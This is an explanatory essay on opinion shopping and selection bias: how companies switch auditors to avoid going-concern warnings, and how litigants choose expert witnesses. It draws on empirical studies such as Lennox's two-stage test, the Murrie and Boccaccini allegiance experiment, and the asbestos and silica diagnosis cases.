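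Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, yet Bayesian*, reached a similar conclusion for parties who pay to produce evidence. Each side shows only the results that help it, and the jury takes them at face value. The verdict can still be correct because evidence for the truth is cheaper to find.

In a simple version of this argument, a plaintiff and a defendant can each test a product for $1,000 a time. The product is faulty, and 70% of tests would show it. The plaintiff therefore spends about $1,430 for each helpful result, and the defendant about $3,330. The jury divides the $1 million in dispute according to the share of results that favour each side.

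Each side keeps testing until another helpful result would cost more than it adds to that side's share. If *h* is the number of results the plaintiff shows and *t* the number the defendant shows, these conditions are:

$1,000,000 × *t* / (*h* + *t*)² = $1,000 / 0.7 for the plaintiff

$1,000,000 × *h* / (*h* + *t*)² = $1,000 / 0.3 for the defendant

Dividing the second by the first gives *h*/*t* = 0.7/0.3. The plaintiff shows 147 results and the defendant 63, so exactly 70% of the results the jury sees favour the plaintiff, and the jury gets the right answer without correcting for selection.

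The result can hold even when the jury is biased. Suppose jurors start out favouring the plaintiff as much as if they had already seen 40 results on that side. The plaintiff then needs to show only 107 more and saves the cost of the rest, so the jury again ends up at 70%.

However, the argument depends on several conditions that real trials often fail to meet:

- **Costs and stakes must be equal.** If the defendant can run tests at half the plaintiff's price, the jury ends up at 54% instead of 70%. A difference in what the two sides stand to win or lose has the same kind of effect.
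- **The bias must not be too strong.** If jurors start out as if they had seen 200 results for the plaintiff, the plaintiff has no reason to show any, and the defendant stops before fully correcting them. The jury settles on about 82%.
- **The jury must be able to see how much each side found.** If the court hears one expert from each side, it sees one favourable opinion against another, whatever the truth. This is close to Gelbach's model, in which the experts' testimony ends up worthless.

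The process is also expensive. Each side in the example runs 210 tests, so together they spend $420,000 on a dispute over $1 million. A neutral expert could run a few dozen tests for far less and give the jury a reasonable estimate.

### What an audience needs in order to discount

Few audiences outside a courtroom have an opponent of the client working on their behalf, so most must discount the advice themselves. To do this, they need to know which answer the client wanted and roughly how often clients obtain opinions they do not show. In the case taken from Dye, where the true frequency is 0.6 and silence should lower the probability to 0.29, an audience that estimates the frequency at 0.2 will lower the probability only to 0.44. An audience that estimates it at 0.9 will lower the probability to 0.09, which is far too harsh on clients that never asked for an opinion. Seeing which advisers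 a client has approached would remove most of this guesswork, even if the client could withhold their replies.

An audience must also have a reason to act on its suspicions. Bolton and colleagues point out that regulations restricting fund managers to highly rated investments can encourage them to take ratings at face value. Such a manager may know that issuers shop for ratings and still buy a bond because its rating makes the purchase permissible.

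## Companies that change auditors for a better opinion

When a company dismisses its auditor, investors never see the opinion that auditor would have given. Researchers have to estimate that missing opinion to find out whether opinion shopping works. The first researchers to study the question compared only the opinions companies received, and their results seemed to show that shopping fails.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, collected 19,273 audit opinions on US companies from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 93% were clean or carried only harmless remarks, such as a note that an accounting principle had changed. About nine in ten of the unfavourable opinions were going-concern opinions, so a company that shops for a better opinion is usually trying to avoid one of these warnings.

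US auditors who doubt that a company will survive the coming year first review the managers' plans, and issue a warning if the plans don't remove the doubt. Choi, Chung and colleagues point out in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (2014) that a warning can depress the share price, lead to a credit downgrade and make it harder to raise money. A struggling company has good reason to fear a warning, since losing access to money may make a possible failure likely.

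An auditor can err by warning about a company that survives or by giving a clean opinion to one that goes bankrupt. *Do Publicly Traded Companies Engage in Opinion Shopping* (Desai, Kidwell and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that auditors had warned about 40% of US companies that went bankrupt before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, and 70% of those that went bankrupt afterwards. If auditors' readiness to warn can change that much within a few years, it probably also differs between auditors at any given time, so a company could shop for one less likely to warn.

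### Why shopping seemed to fail

Chow and Rice (1982) found that companies that changed auditors after a qualified opinion were no less likely to receive another than companies that kept their auditors. Krishnan (1994) found that new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than their predecessors' last ones. Smith (1986) looked at 139 auditor changes that followed an unfavourable opinion and suspected shopping in only five. DeFond and colleagues list Smith's study among those that found no benefit from switching, while Desai and colleagues cite it as evidence that shopping can work.

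Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, argued that these comparisons used the wrong benchmark. A company shops successfully if its opinion is better than the one it would have received had it made the opposite choice about changing auditors. Last year's opinion is a poor substitute for that hypothetical opinion, because the company's condition may have changed since. Companies that kept their auditors are also a poor comparison, since some may have stayed because they expected a new auditor to be harsher.

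An invented example shows how misleading the observed opinions can be. It has 100 companies whose business is getting worse and 100 whose business is stable. The table gives the number of going-concern warnings in each group, including those that auditors would have issued if the companies had chosen differently.

| Invented group | Warnings last year | This year, if all stay | This year, if all change | What they do |
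|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worsening companies | 20 | 60 | 40 | Change auditor |
| 100 stable companies | 10 | 10 | 15 | Stay |

The worsening companies avoided 20 warnings by changing auditors, and the stable companies avoided 5 by staying. If both groups had done the opposite, they would have received 75 warnings in total instead of 50. But to a researcher who looks only at the actual opinions, changing auditors looks useless or harmful, because warnings doubled from 20 to 40 among the companies that changed, and those companies received four times as many warnings as the companies that stayed.

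### Estimating the missing opinion

A researcher cannot observe the figures of 60 and 15 in the example, so Lennox's test estimates them from similar companies that made the opposite choice about changing auditors. Companies change auditors for many reasons, such as lower fees, so some worsening companies stay and some stable ones leave. The opinions they receive give some indication of what similar companies would have received if they had made the same choice.

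Lennox first applied the test to British companies from 1988 to 1994 and found that they would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choices about whether to change auditors. In a later study of US companies, he compared 828 dismissals with 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. He left out resignations because the auditor, not the company, made that decision.

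The first stage estimates each company's risk of an unfavourable opinion. It gives the company a score:

score = *a* + *b* × (last year's opinion) + *c* × (finances) + *d* × (new auditor) + *e* × (new auditor × last year's opinion) + *f* × (new auditor × finances)

"New auditor" is 1 if the company changed auditors and 0 if it didn't, and last year's opinion is 1 if it was unfavourable and 0 if it was clean. The finances include profitability, debt, size and growth. A probit model, which is based on the bell curve, then converts the score into a probability, and a score of zero gives 50%. The last two terms matter most for the test because they allow a new auditor to be harsher than the old one towards some companies and more lenient towards others.

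Lennox found that changing auditors added 0.17 to a company's score for the risk of an unfavourable opinion if its last opinion was clean, but subtracted 0.68 if its last opinion was unfavourable. If a company had a 50% risk with its current auditor, changing auditors would, with everything else equal, raise the risk to 57% after a clean opinion and cut it to 25% after an unfavourable one.

Each company now has two estimated risks, *P*₀ if it stays and *P*₁ if it changes, although only one of the two choices actually happened. The second stage asks whether the difference between them helps to predict dismissals:

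dismissal score = *g* + *h* × (*P*₀ − *P*₁) + *k* × (other characteristics of the company)

If companies ignored the likely opinion when choosing an auditor, *h* should be close to zero. A positive value means that companies tend to choose whichever auditor, current or new, is likely to be more favourable. Lennox's estimate was 1.77, more than six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

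The effect is modest. An average company in the sample had a 4.3% chance of dismissing its auditor. Lennox estimates that an expected gain of 18 percentage points would raise that chance to about 8%, so even companies with much to gain from a change usually kept their auditors.

#### The figure of 17%

Lennox attributes a dismissal to opinion shopping whenever the predicted risk is lower with the new auditor, which was true of 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%. Changing auditors cut the predicted risk for these 142 companies by 18 percentage points on average and raised it for the other 686 by 1.7 points. The average reduction across all 828 is less than two points, which helps explain why earlier researchers who pooled all switches found no improvement.

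A company that stood to gain from dismissing its auditor did not necessarily do so for that reason. If the expected gain roughly doubled these companies' chance of dismissing their auditors, as in the calculation above, about half of the 142 would have changed auditors anyway. Shopping would then account for closer to 8% of dismissals than 17%. But managers know things about their companies and auditors that do not appear in the accounts, so some of the other 686 may have been shopping too.

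The timing of the dismissals fits Lennox's interpretation. The median dismissal he classes as shopping came 28 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 85 days for the others. A company that waits has a better idea of what its auditor will say and leaves the new auditor less time to find problems. It may also have needed longer to find someone willing.

Lennox also looked at the reactions of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's dealings with its auditor. They approved only 38% of the dismissals he classes as shopping, compared with 65% of the rest. He infers that the committees that didn't approve a dismissal disapproved of it, rather than that nobody consulted them, because committees met about as often in the shopping cases as in the others. Independent members were also more likely to leave committees that disapproved, whether because they resigned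 in protest or because managers removed them. These reactions are probably his best evidence on motive, since committee members could see more of the company's reasons than any outsider.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

The test assumes that companies that changed auditors are similar to those that did not, after allowing for their finances and last year's opinion. But the two groups may differ in ways that researchers cannot see. Suppose some companies with an unfavourable opinion last year have privately arranged a new loan, and the lender wants them to use a different auditor. With the loan in place, any auditor would give them a clean opinion. The improvement would appear in Lennox's first equation as an effect of changing auditors, so the equation would predict a gain from switching for other companies with an unfavourable opinion last year. If companies with unfavourable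 opinions also change auditors more often than most, the second equation will show apparent shopping even though nobody chose an auditor for the opinion.

Anger could produce a similar result, since managers may dismiss an auditor over a bad opinion without expecting a better one from the next. Lennox's second equation controls for the company's finances but not for last year's opinion, so some of these dismissals could look like shopping in its results. The timing is evidence against this explanation, because an angry manager would probably dismiss the auditor soon after the bad opinion rather than just before the next one was due. It is weaker evidence against the private loan, which a company might arrange at any time of year.

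The test also has trouble distinguishing companies that kept their auditor because it was already the more favourable choice from companies whose auditor gave way to a threat of dismissal.

### Competition and smaller audit firms

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Lennox's study, made audit committees responsible for hiring the auditor and required auditors to give an opinion on internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Newton, Persellin and colleagues tested whether companies shop for these opinions too in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (2016). An auditor must give an adverse opinion after finding a "material weakness", a problem with the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts. A lesser problem is a "significant deficiency", which the auditor reports only to the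 managers and the audit committee. Deciding between the two takes judgement, so a company can reasonably hope that another auditor will classify the same problem as the lesser one.

Newton and colleagues adapted Lennox's test to 11,361 annual observations of US companies from 2005 to 2011. Each company had been audited the year before by one of the "Big 4", the four largest accounting firms. Companies dismissed their auditor in 322 cases, and tended to do so when a new auditor was less likely to give an adverse opinion. The evidence was weaker when the researchers left out companies that moved to firms outside the Big 4.

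They also measured competition in three ways, including by comparing an audit office's share of local fees with that of its closest rival. On all three measures, their main test found shopping in the more competitive half of the market but not in the less competitive half. An alternative version of the test found some in both halves, but more consistently in the more competitive one. Competition gives a company more auditors to choose from and makes each auditor more anxious about losing the client, and the test cannot show which mattered more. As in Lennox's study, the signs of shopping were clearest when companies dismissed their auditors late in the year.

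Newton and colleagues found no sign that companies in their sample shopped to avoid going-concern opinions, although they did find such shopping in data from before the 2002 Act. They suggest that opinions on internal controls had become more important, because investors can often see a company's financial trouble coming but have few other ways to learn that its controls are weak. A simpler explanation may be that their sample contained few relevant cases. Fewer than 1% of the observations had a going-concern opinion, and only 91 were of companies that had received one the year before.

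Desai and colleagues studied financially distressed US companies from 2004 to 2015 and included clients of smaller auditors. They found that companies shopped successfully after a going-concern opinion, and that shopping was more common among those that moved to an auditor outside the Big 4. This could be because smaller firms have less money and reputation to lose in a lawsuit if they give a clean opinion to a company that later fails.

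### Whether the new opinions were worse

A company can meet every condition of Lennox's test and still have a good reason to change auditors. Choi and colleagues distinguish "switching for a different view", in which the company honestly believes its auditor is too strict, from "switching for impaired independence", in which it wants an auditor who will give way to pressure. Both lead to a better opinion, but only the second should clearly make the accounts less reliable, and the new auditor might also charge more for taking the risk.

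Choi and colleagues used a sample of 30,333 annual observations of US companies from 2004 onwards, including 2,524 changes of auditor. Companies that changed when the test predicted a better opinion later restated their accounts more often than other companies, and more of their reported profit depended on managers' discretion. These companies also paid their new auditors higher fees. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the auditors' independence was impaired. The restatements support that view better than the fees do, since an auditor might reasonably charge a struggling new client more for the extra work.

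#### Missed failures

In 2019, Choi and colleagues published a later version of the study, *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion*, which covered only distressed companies. According to the American Accounting Association, which published the paper, they classed 57% of the sample as opinion shoppers. Of these, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the others.

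The 57% is easy to misread because Choi and colleagues counted a company as a shopper if it made the choice, staying or changing, that their model predicted would help it avoid a warning. A company that chose at random would count as a shopper half the time. Most companies keep their auditors every year out of habit, and those whose old auditor happened to be the more favourable choice would also count. This definition also partly explains the lower rate of warnings among shoppers.

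The bankruptcies are more informative because they show which companies really were in danger. In the sample, 142 companies filed for bankruptcy. Among these, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the others. The higher rate was concentrated among shoppers that changed auditors, with little sign of it among those that stayed. The same was true of restatements. If shopping only meant finding an auditor with a more accurate view, shoppers that changed auditors should not have had a higher rate of clean opinions before bankruptcy.

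Choi and colleagues suggest that a new auditor is under more pressure to please the client, because it has to keep the client for some years to recover the cost of learning the business. An auditor that has already recovered that cost can resist more easily. A company that pays for a search and a new auditor's start-up costs may also want the better opinion more than most companies do. But a new auditor knows the business less well, and could simply have missed the danger.

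#### Changes in accounting estimates

DeFond and colleagues studied 1,528 US companies that changed auditors at least once between 2004 and 2015, comparing the three years before each change with the three years after. Before the change, managers used their discretion to revise an accounting estimate in a way that raised profits in 2.0% of years. Afterwards, they did so in about 4.5% of years. The average amount involved, relative to the company's assets, also more than doubled.

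A general upheaval at the company, such as a new management team reviewing everything, might explain both the new auditor and the new estimates. To check this, DeFond and colleagues counted revisions that lowered profits or that outsiders had forced on the company, for example through a court settlement. A company shopping for a better opinion would not need a new auditor to make these revisions, because auditors have little reason to object to them. A general upheaval could have made them more common, but they did not become more common.

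Companies that revised their estimates upwards after changing auditors were also more likely to restate their profits downwards later, and their shares performed worse. They received fewer going-concern opinions, possibly because the higher profits made them look healthier. One of them, Swisher Hygiene, reduced its depreciation by $1.6 million in 2011 by assuming that its assets would last longer. In 2016 the SEC charged it with fraudulent accounting in six other areas in 2011. These results concern only the small minority of companies that made such revisions after changing auditors.

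#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes* (2025) builds on Lennox's framework with US data from 2002 to 2018. Companies with aggressive accounting were more likely to change auditors when they had received favourable opinions. Such a company has no bad opinion to replace, but it may expect the auditor to object next year, or it may want a more permissive one, as DeFond and colleagues' results on estimates suggest.

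The Catholic University of America (2026) describes a similar test by Felix and co-authors, which concerns goodwill. When a company buys another for more than the value of its separate assets, it records the difference as goodwill and must check every year whether the goodwill is still worth that much. Lowering the recorded value, called a write-down, suggests that the purchase was a mistake and can reduce executives' pay. Felix and co-authors compared what would probably have happened if each company had kept or dismissed its auditor. Under certain conditions, companies that changed auditors were less likely to report a write-down that year, and the write-downs they did report may have been smaller. The value of goodwill depends heavily on forecasts, so some of these companies may have honestly disagreed with their old auditors. Evidence of larger write-downs a few years later would make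 that explanation less likely.

### Changing partners or offices within one firm

A company can also seek a different opinion without changing accounting firms. Before Enron collapsed, Carl Bass, a partner at Arthur Andersen, questioned some of the company's accounting. Andersen, which audited Enron, removed him from the account under pressure from Enron's managers. Andersen's name stayed on the audit report, so investors had no reason to ask what had happened.

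In China, the partners in charge of an audit have to sign the report, so researchers can see when a company's partners change. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, applied Lennox's test to 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012 and found that companies successfully shopped for partners. When a company's opinion improved after a change, the new partner had a record of giving clean opinions more readily than the old one. Shopping was more likely to succeed when the client was economically important to the accounting firm. It was less likely to when the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation, perhaps because the partners had more of their own money at risk. Successful shoppers also had lower-quality earnings, which suggests they had found a more lenient partner rather than a more accurate one.

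*Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) ran the same kind of test in Spain. It found that companies shopped successfully by changing accounting firms, but found no evidence that companies did so by changing audit partners. The Chinese result therefore may not hold in other countries. Chen, Peng and colleagues chose China partly because they expected shopping to be easier there, where accounting firms competed fiercely for clients, had weak internal quality controls and faced little risk of being sued.

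The study of US office switches by Chen, Francis and Hou, discussed in the previous section, is the main evidence that opinion shopping can be benign. They too used Lennox's test, but the companies that shopped successfully tended to be sound and to have better-quality earnings afterwards. The Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a pretty picture or an accurate one* explains how offices of the same firm can reach different opinions. The offices work from standard audit plans, but their auditors still have to use judgement and differ in their experience and knowledge of particular industries. A sound company may therefore move to an office that understands its business better.

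The Chinese and US companies did much the same thing and got the same result on Lennox's test, but the findings on their earnings quality were opposite. The risk of lawsuits may explain part of the difference. If one office of a US audit firm gives a clean opinion to a failing client, the whole firm can suffer, so it has reason to stop its offices from competing to be the most lenient. Chinese audit firms had less to fear from a faulty opinion and more reason to give an important client the partner it wanted.

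## Expert witnesses chosen by the parties who need them

Trial lawyers are expected to hire experts who will help their side, whereas companies rarely admit to changing auditors for a better opinion. In an adversarial trial, each party presents its case to a neutral judge or jury, and finds and pays its own expert witnesses. The jury can therefore guess that a party chose its expert because the opinion was useful, but it usually doesn't know how many other experts the party tried first.

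### How lawyers find and drop experts

Lawyers can often predict an expert's opinion before paying for it, because experts who testify regularly acquire a reputation. In *Part I*, a 2004 article on asbestos lawsuits from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the medico-legal expert Leonard Berlin said that claimants' lawyers get to know which doctors tend to see disease on X-rays and call them very frequently. He said the lawyers don't care whether a doctor over-reads X-rays out of ignorance or for a worse reason.

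A lawyer can also hire an expert as a consultant, hear the opinion in private, and only then decide whether to name the expert as a witness. Under the US federal rules for civil cases, an expert hired to testify must normally give the other side a report that sets out the expert's opinions, the data behind them, the fee, and the cases in which the expert has testified over the previous four years. But the other side ordinarily cannot question a consultant whom a party does not plan to call without showing exceptional circumstances. The rules also protect drafts of the testifying expert's report from disclosure.

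A lawyer who consults five engineers and calls only the fifth can therefore usually keep the first four opinions private. Gelbach modelled this kind of search. Lawyers also have a reason to test experts before naming them, since an opponent will notice if a named witness disappears from the list.

Sometimes a lawyer needs only one expert, because the same data can support several analyses and the expert can report the one that helps. In *Unsticking Litigation Science*, Beerdsen (2025) calls this freedom "analytical flexibility". She argues that social scientists have worked for the past fifteen years to eliminate it from their own research, but that science produced for litigation has not kept up.

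### Hired guns, loyal experts and honest outliers

Bernstein's *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution* (2008) describes how a party's choice of expert can bias testimony. Some experts are hired guns who knowingly adapt their opinions to the lawyer's needs. Others mean to be objective but lean towards the client without noticing. Bernstein quotes Sir George Jessel, a nineteenth-century English judge, on the "natural bias to do something serviceable for those who employ you". He worries especially about forensic scientists in government crime laboratories, who tend to identify with the prosecutors they work for.

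The third kind of expert is an honest outlier, who holds an unusual view and would hold it no matter who was paying. The hired gun and the unconsciously biased expert both adjust their opinions to suit the client, while the outlier reaches the jury only because the client chose someone who already held a helpful view.

In Bernstein's example, 42 of the country's 50 Picasso experts would call a painting genuine and eight would call it counterfeit. A party that needs an expert to call it counterfeit and approaches them at random will find one after about six attempts on average. The jury then hears a sincere expert from each side and thinks the question is close. If the court had chosen two of the 50 at random, there would have been a 70% chance that both would call the painting genuine.

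Selection can also keep typical estimates from the jury. Bernstein imagines experts whose estimates of a claimant's damages run from $100,000 to $800,000, with most near $350,000. Each side calls an expert from the end of the range that favors it, so the jury hears no figure near $350,000. A jury that split the difference would award $450,000.

### Why trial records cannot separate selection from accommodation

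Some US states can confine a sex offender indefinitely after his prison sentence if he seems likely to offend again. The evidence often comes from opposing psychologists who have scored the same man on the same checklist. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) describes research in which the state's experts reported much higher scores than the defence's. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) cites similar findings from Canada.

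Adversarial allegiance would produce these gaps, but so could selection. Suppose prosecution experts give an offender 28 points on average and defence experts give him 22. Perhaps all of them began near 25 and moved three points towards the side that hired them. But some psychologists give everyone higher scores than their colleagues do. If prosecutors hire the high scorers and defence lawyers hire the low ones, the same gap appears without anyone changing an opinion. Lawyers might also hire at random and call only the experts whose scores help. Experts in real cases may also have different information, since each can interview the offender separately.

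Experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists from whom they would accept work in death penalty cases. Of these, 68% would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would refuse all three. Another 9% would refuse only the prosecution, and nobody would refuse only the defence.

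The psychologists who would refuse only the prosecution were the most opposed to the death penalty. Their support for it averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.3 among those willing to work for anyone. But there were only 18 of them, so the average among everyone open to the defence was about 3.2, almost the same as the 3.3 among those open to the prosecution. This much self-selection would probably not create a large gap in testimony by itself, but lawyers could widen the gap by choosing the most sympathetic experts from each group.

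### Assigning experts to sides at random

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, removed selection by assigning experts to sides at random. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training if they would return a few weeks later to score case files for pay. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer then spent 15 minutes with the participants, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence.

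RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a reposted account by a forensic psychologist, describes how one lawyer briefed two groups of psychologists. Speaking as a prosecutor to one group, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were a select group and more likely than others to reoffend. Speaking as a defence lawyer to the other, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk. He hinted to both groups that more work might follow. Both groups then scored files from the same real cases.

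They used two instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) gives a score of up to 40 and requires the evaluator to judge traits such as glibness and superficial charm. The Static-99R estimates how likely a convicted sex offender is to reoffend and requires less judgement.

In all three main cases, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence group. Static-99R scores differed in the same direction but by less, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of four cases. The largest effect in the experiment was *d* = 0.85, meaning the two groups' averages were 0.85 of a standard deviation apart. If scores follow a bell curve, a random prosecution expert would then give a higher score than a random defence expert about 73% of the time.

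Accounts of the experiment differ on the number of participants. Pacific Standard reports that 118 experts signed up and 108 returned to score the files, and the published abstract also gives 108. Four experts guessed that they were being deceived. According to RSOL Wisconsin, the researchers discarded their data, which would leave 104 if all four were among the 108. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, give the number as 100, perhaps rounding.

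#### How large the effect was

The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had opposed each other in court. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. That benchmark is based on the PCL-R's usual reliability, but these experts disagreed far more than usual even when they were on the same side. In one case, the prosecution group's scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and the defence group's from about 17 to 34.

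A rough calculation separates this general disagreement from allegiance. If scores follow a bell curve, an average gap of three points and a 29% rate of large gaps imply that each side's scores have a standard deviation of just under four points. With that much disagreement and no allegiance, the prosecution's score would be more than six points higher in about 13% of pairs. Allegiance therefore seems to have roughly doubled the rate of large gaps in the prosecution's favour, rather than multiplied it by ten. The difference still matters because the usual danger threshold on the PCL-R is 30, according to Pacific Standard.

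Since the experts were randomly assigned to sides, selection cannot explain the result. Accommodation can therefore occur without selection, and both may occur in a real trial. Neither the experiment nor the trial records show how much each contributes to the gap in court. The researchers expect accommodation to be stronger in practice, because experts may work with a lawyer for weeks or months instead of 15 minutes. But their participants only scored files, and the prospect of cross-examination might restrain some experts in court.

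#### Who gave way, and why

In *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Bernstein thought the experiment mainly showed unconscious bias, although some participants may have acted as hired guns. Follow-up surveys fit the explanation of unconscious bias. According to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, participants agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field but mostly thought themselves fairly free of it. Public employees blamed private practitioners, and older clinicians blamed younger ones. Experts who believe they are free of bias will sincerely deny it when a lawyer asks.

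The researchers found no characteristic that predicted which experts would be swayed. The study's design also cannot show what swayed them, because they learned about their side, its view of the offenders and the chance of more work all at once. An expert who believed that the prosecution brought only dangerous offenders to trial might have read an ambiguous file more harshly without caring who paid.

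A more structured test doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because experts still choose how to present a score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 evaluators by Chevalier and colleagues. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting Static-99R scores in ways that made the risk look as low as possible. The evaluators already had a usual side, so selection may again explain part of the difference.

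### Later experiments with mixed results

McAuliff and Arter (2016) found allegiance only under some conditions. They asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated abuse case. Half the experts thought the prosecution wanted them, and half thought the defence did. The interview was either fairly sound or full of suggestive questioning. When it was fairly sound, the prosecution's experts planned to say more in its favour than the defence's experts did. When it was badly flawed, experts on both sides focused on its faults. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* quotes the results at length, although its title states the opposite of this finding.

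Which side hired the experts had no significant effect on their ratings of the child's accuracy or the interview's quality. In this experiment, allegiance had more effect on which facts the experts would stress than on what they believed. The experts were also more willing to testify for the prosecution when the interview was sound and for the defence when it was flawed. This kind of self-selection is harmless because it sends experts to the side the evidence supports.

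In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*, Sauerland and colleagues (2020) gave students a case file and a letter of appointment that stressed one side's evidence. In all three experiments, each with 123 to 143 participants, the students leaned towards the side that had appointed them. Telling them to consider arguments for and against the accusation did not remove the bias. But Otzipka and Volbert report that Arbiyah and colleagues could not reproduce the effect using the same materials and letters.

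Otzipka and Volbert then ran their own experiment in Germany with 159 participants who knew how to assess the credibility of witnesses. Each assessed the same ambiguous abuse case for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and rated how likely the accusation was to be true from 0 to 100. The defence's experts averaged about 20, the alleged victim's 27 and the court's 28. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), so it is unclear whether the client affected the ratings. The defence's experts did choose significantly more evidence against the accusation than the alleged victim's experts, but the difference was small. A structured method for comparing rival explanations made no significant difference to either measure.

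More than half of the German participants were students, and only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology. None of these later researchers repeated the original test, in which practising experts scored risk instruments for a client they believed was real. The deception may also be hard to repeat. "We're pretty sure they'll never believe us again," Boccaccini told Pacific Standard.

### X-rays read for thousands of claims

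Law firms that bring thousands of similar claims can use selection on a much larger scale. In the United States, people who claim compensation for lung disease caused by dust usually need a chest X-ray classified by a "B reader", a physician who has passed a federal examination in reading such films. Gitlin and colleagues (2004) collected 551 films from asbestos lawsuits and had six independent B readers reread them. According to AuntMinnie's *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony*, the claimants' readers had found abnormal lung tissue in 95.9% of the 492 films analysed, while the independent readers found it in 4.5% of their 2,952 readings.

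The 95.9% figure is a poor measure of how often the claimants' readers reported disease overall, because the films were in the study only after lawyers had used them to support claims, and the lawyers had used them because the readings were positive. One claimants' lawyer said his firm's readers generally found asbestos damage in only about 15% of cases, AuntMinnie reported in a follow-up article a month later.

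Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers X-rayed, and 10 of them have damaged lungs. The reader it hires finds all 10 but also wrongly reports damage in 139 of the other 990 (14%). The reader is right about 86% of the films. But if the firm files claims only for the 149 workers with positive readings, 93% of the readings that reach the court are wrong.

The gap that Gitlin and colleagues found could therefore have arisen without readers inventing disease on nearly every film. They considered it too large to be ordinary disagreement between readers, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004). That would be a strong argument if the films had been a random sample, but discarding the negative readings makes ordinary disagreement look much larger. Accommodation may still have played a part, and so may the selection of readers, since a defence lawyer had noticed that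 claimants' lawyers kept returning to the same ones.

That lawyer, David Setter, also helped to start the study, so one side's interests influenced which question the researchers asked. The researchers did not re-read films that defendants' readers had cleared, so they cannot say whether those readers missed disease. Attfield and Petsonk (2004), in *Proficiency, Procedures, and "B" Readers' Classifications of Radiographs for Pneumoconiosis*, argue that there is no gold standard for such readings and that poor procedures allow bias in either direction. The 4.5% is therefore a second opinion from six competent readers rather than the true rate of disease.

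#### The silica cases

A year later, a federal judge in Texas examined an even larger set of diagnoses. Inhaling silica dust can cause silicosis, a lung disease, and plaintiffs filed 9,837 silicosis claims in Mississippi in 2003 and 2004, according to a note by the law firm K&L Gates. The federal courts had combined 111 cases, with more than 10,000 plaintiffs, for the stages before trial. In *In Re Silica Products Liability Litigation*, Jack (2005) had to decide whether the diagnosing doctors' method was reliable enough for a court to hear their testimony.

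Behrens and Schaecher (2010), in *RAND Institute for Civil Justice Report on the Abuse of Medical Diagnostic Practices in Mass Litigation*, report that Judge Janis Jack found "fatally unreliable" diagnoses in all but one of some ten thousand silica cases and concluded that the claims were "manufactured for money".

The ruling did not settle most of the claims. PropertyCasualty360's *Judge Slams Silica Evidence* (2005) reports that the judge kept about 20 of the cases and sent 90 back to state courts because she had no jurisdiction over them. An unreliable diagnosis also doesn't prove that the person is healthy. The ruling doesn't establish whether the lawyers found doctors who already diagnosed silicosis too readily or the doctors supplied what they knew the lawyers wanted. The judge wrote that the record did not reveal who had devised the scheme.

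### Whether the other side can correct the bias

The main argument for letting the parties choose, as Bernstein sets it out, is that litigants have far more to gain than a court official does from finding a competent expert who can show that the accepted view is wrong. If they find a bad expert instead, the other side can cross-examine that expert and call its own.

The silica cases support this defence. The defendants faced thousands of claims, so they had the money and the motive to investigate the diagnoses. *Judge's Order Shows Contempt for Doctors' and Lawyers' Tactics* (Inman, 2005) reports that their evidence at a three-day hearing in February 2005 showed that many of the diagnoses were faulty or barely existed. Combining the cases probably helped too, since a defendant looking at a single claim would have seen only one doubtful diagnosis.

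Few parties have such resources. Bernstein (2009), in *The Unfinished Daubert Revolution*, observes that defence lawyers in criminal cases often fail to challenge doubtful forensic evidence, because many are overworked and cannot pay for an investigation. Most forensic scientists work for laboratories that the prosecution controls and that do not let them assist defendants. The jury may then hear only the expert the prosecution chose.

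Cross-examination is also better at exposing a bad method than a selective choice of experts. A lawyer who attacks the other side's expert for taking money is paying one too. An expert who honestly holds an outlying view has nothing to confess, and questioning is unlikely to reveal that 42 colleagues disagree. Rival experts can correct for selection only if the jury can tell how much support each side found. Models of selective evidence in court require the same condition.

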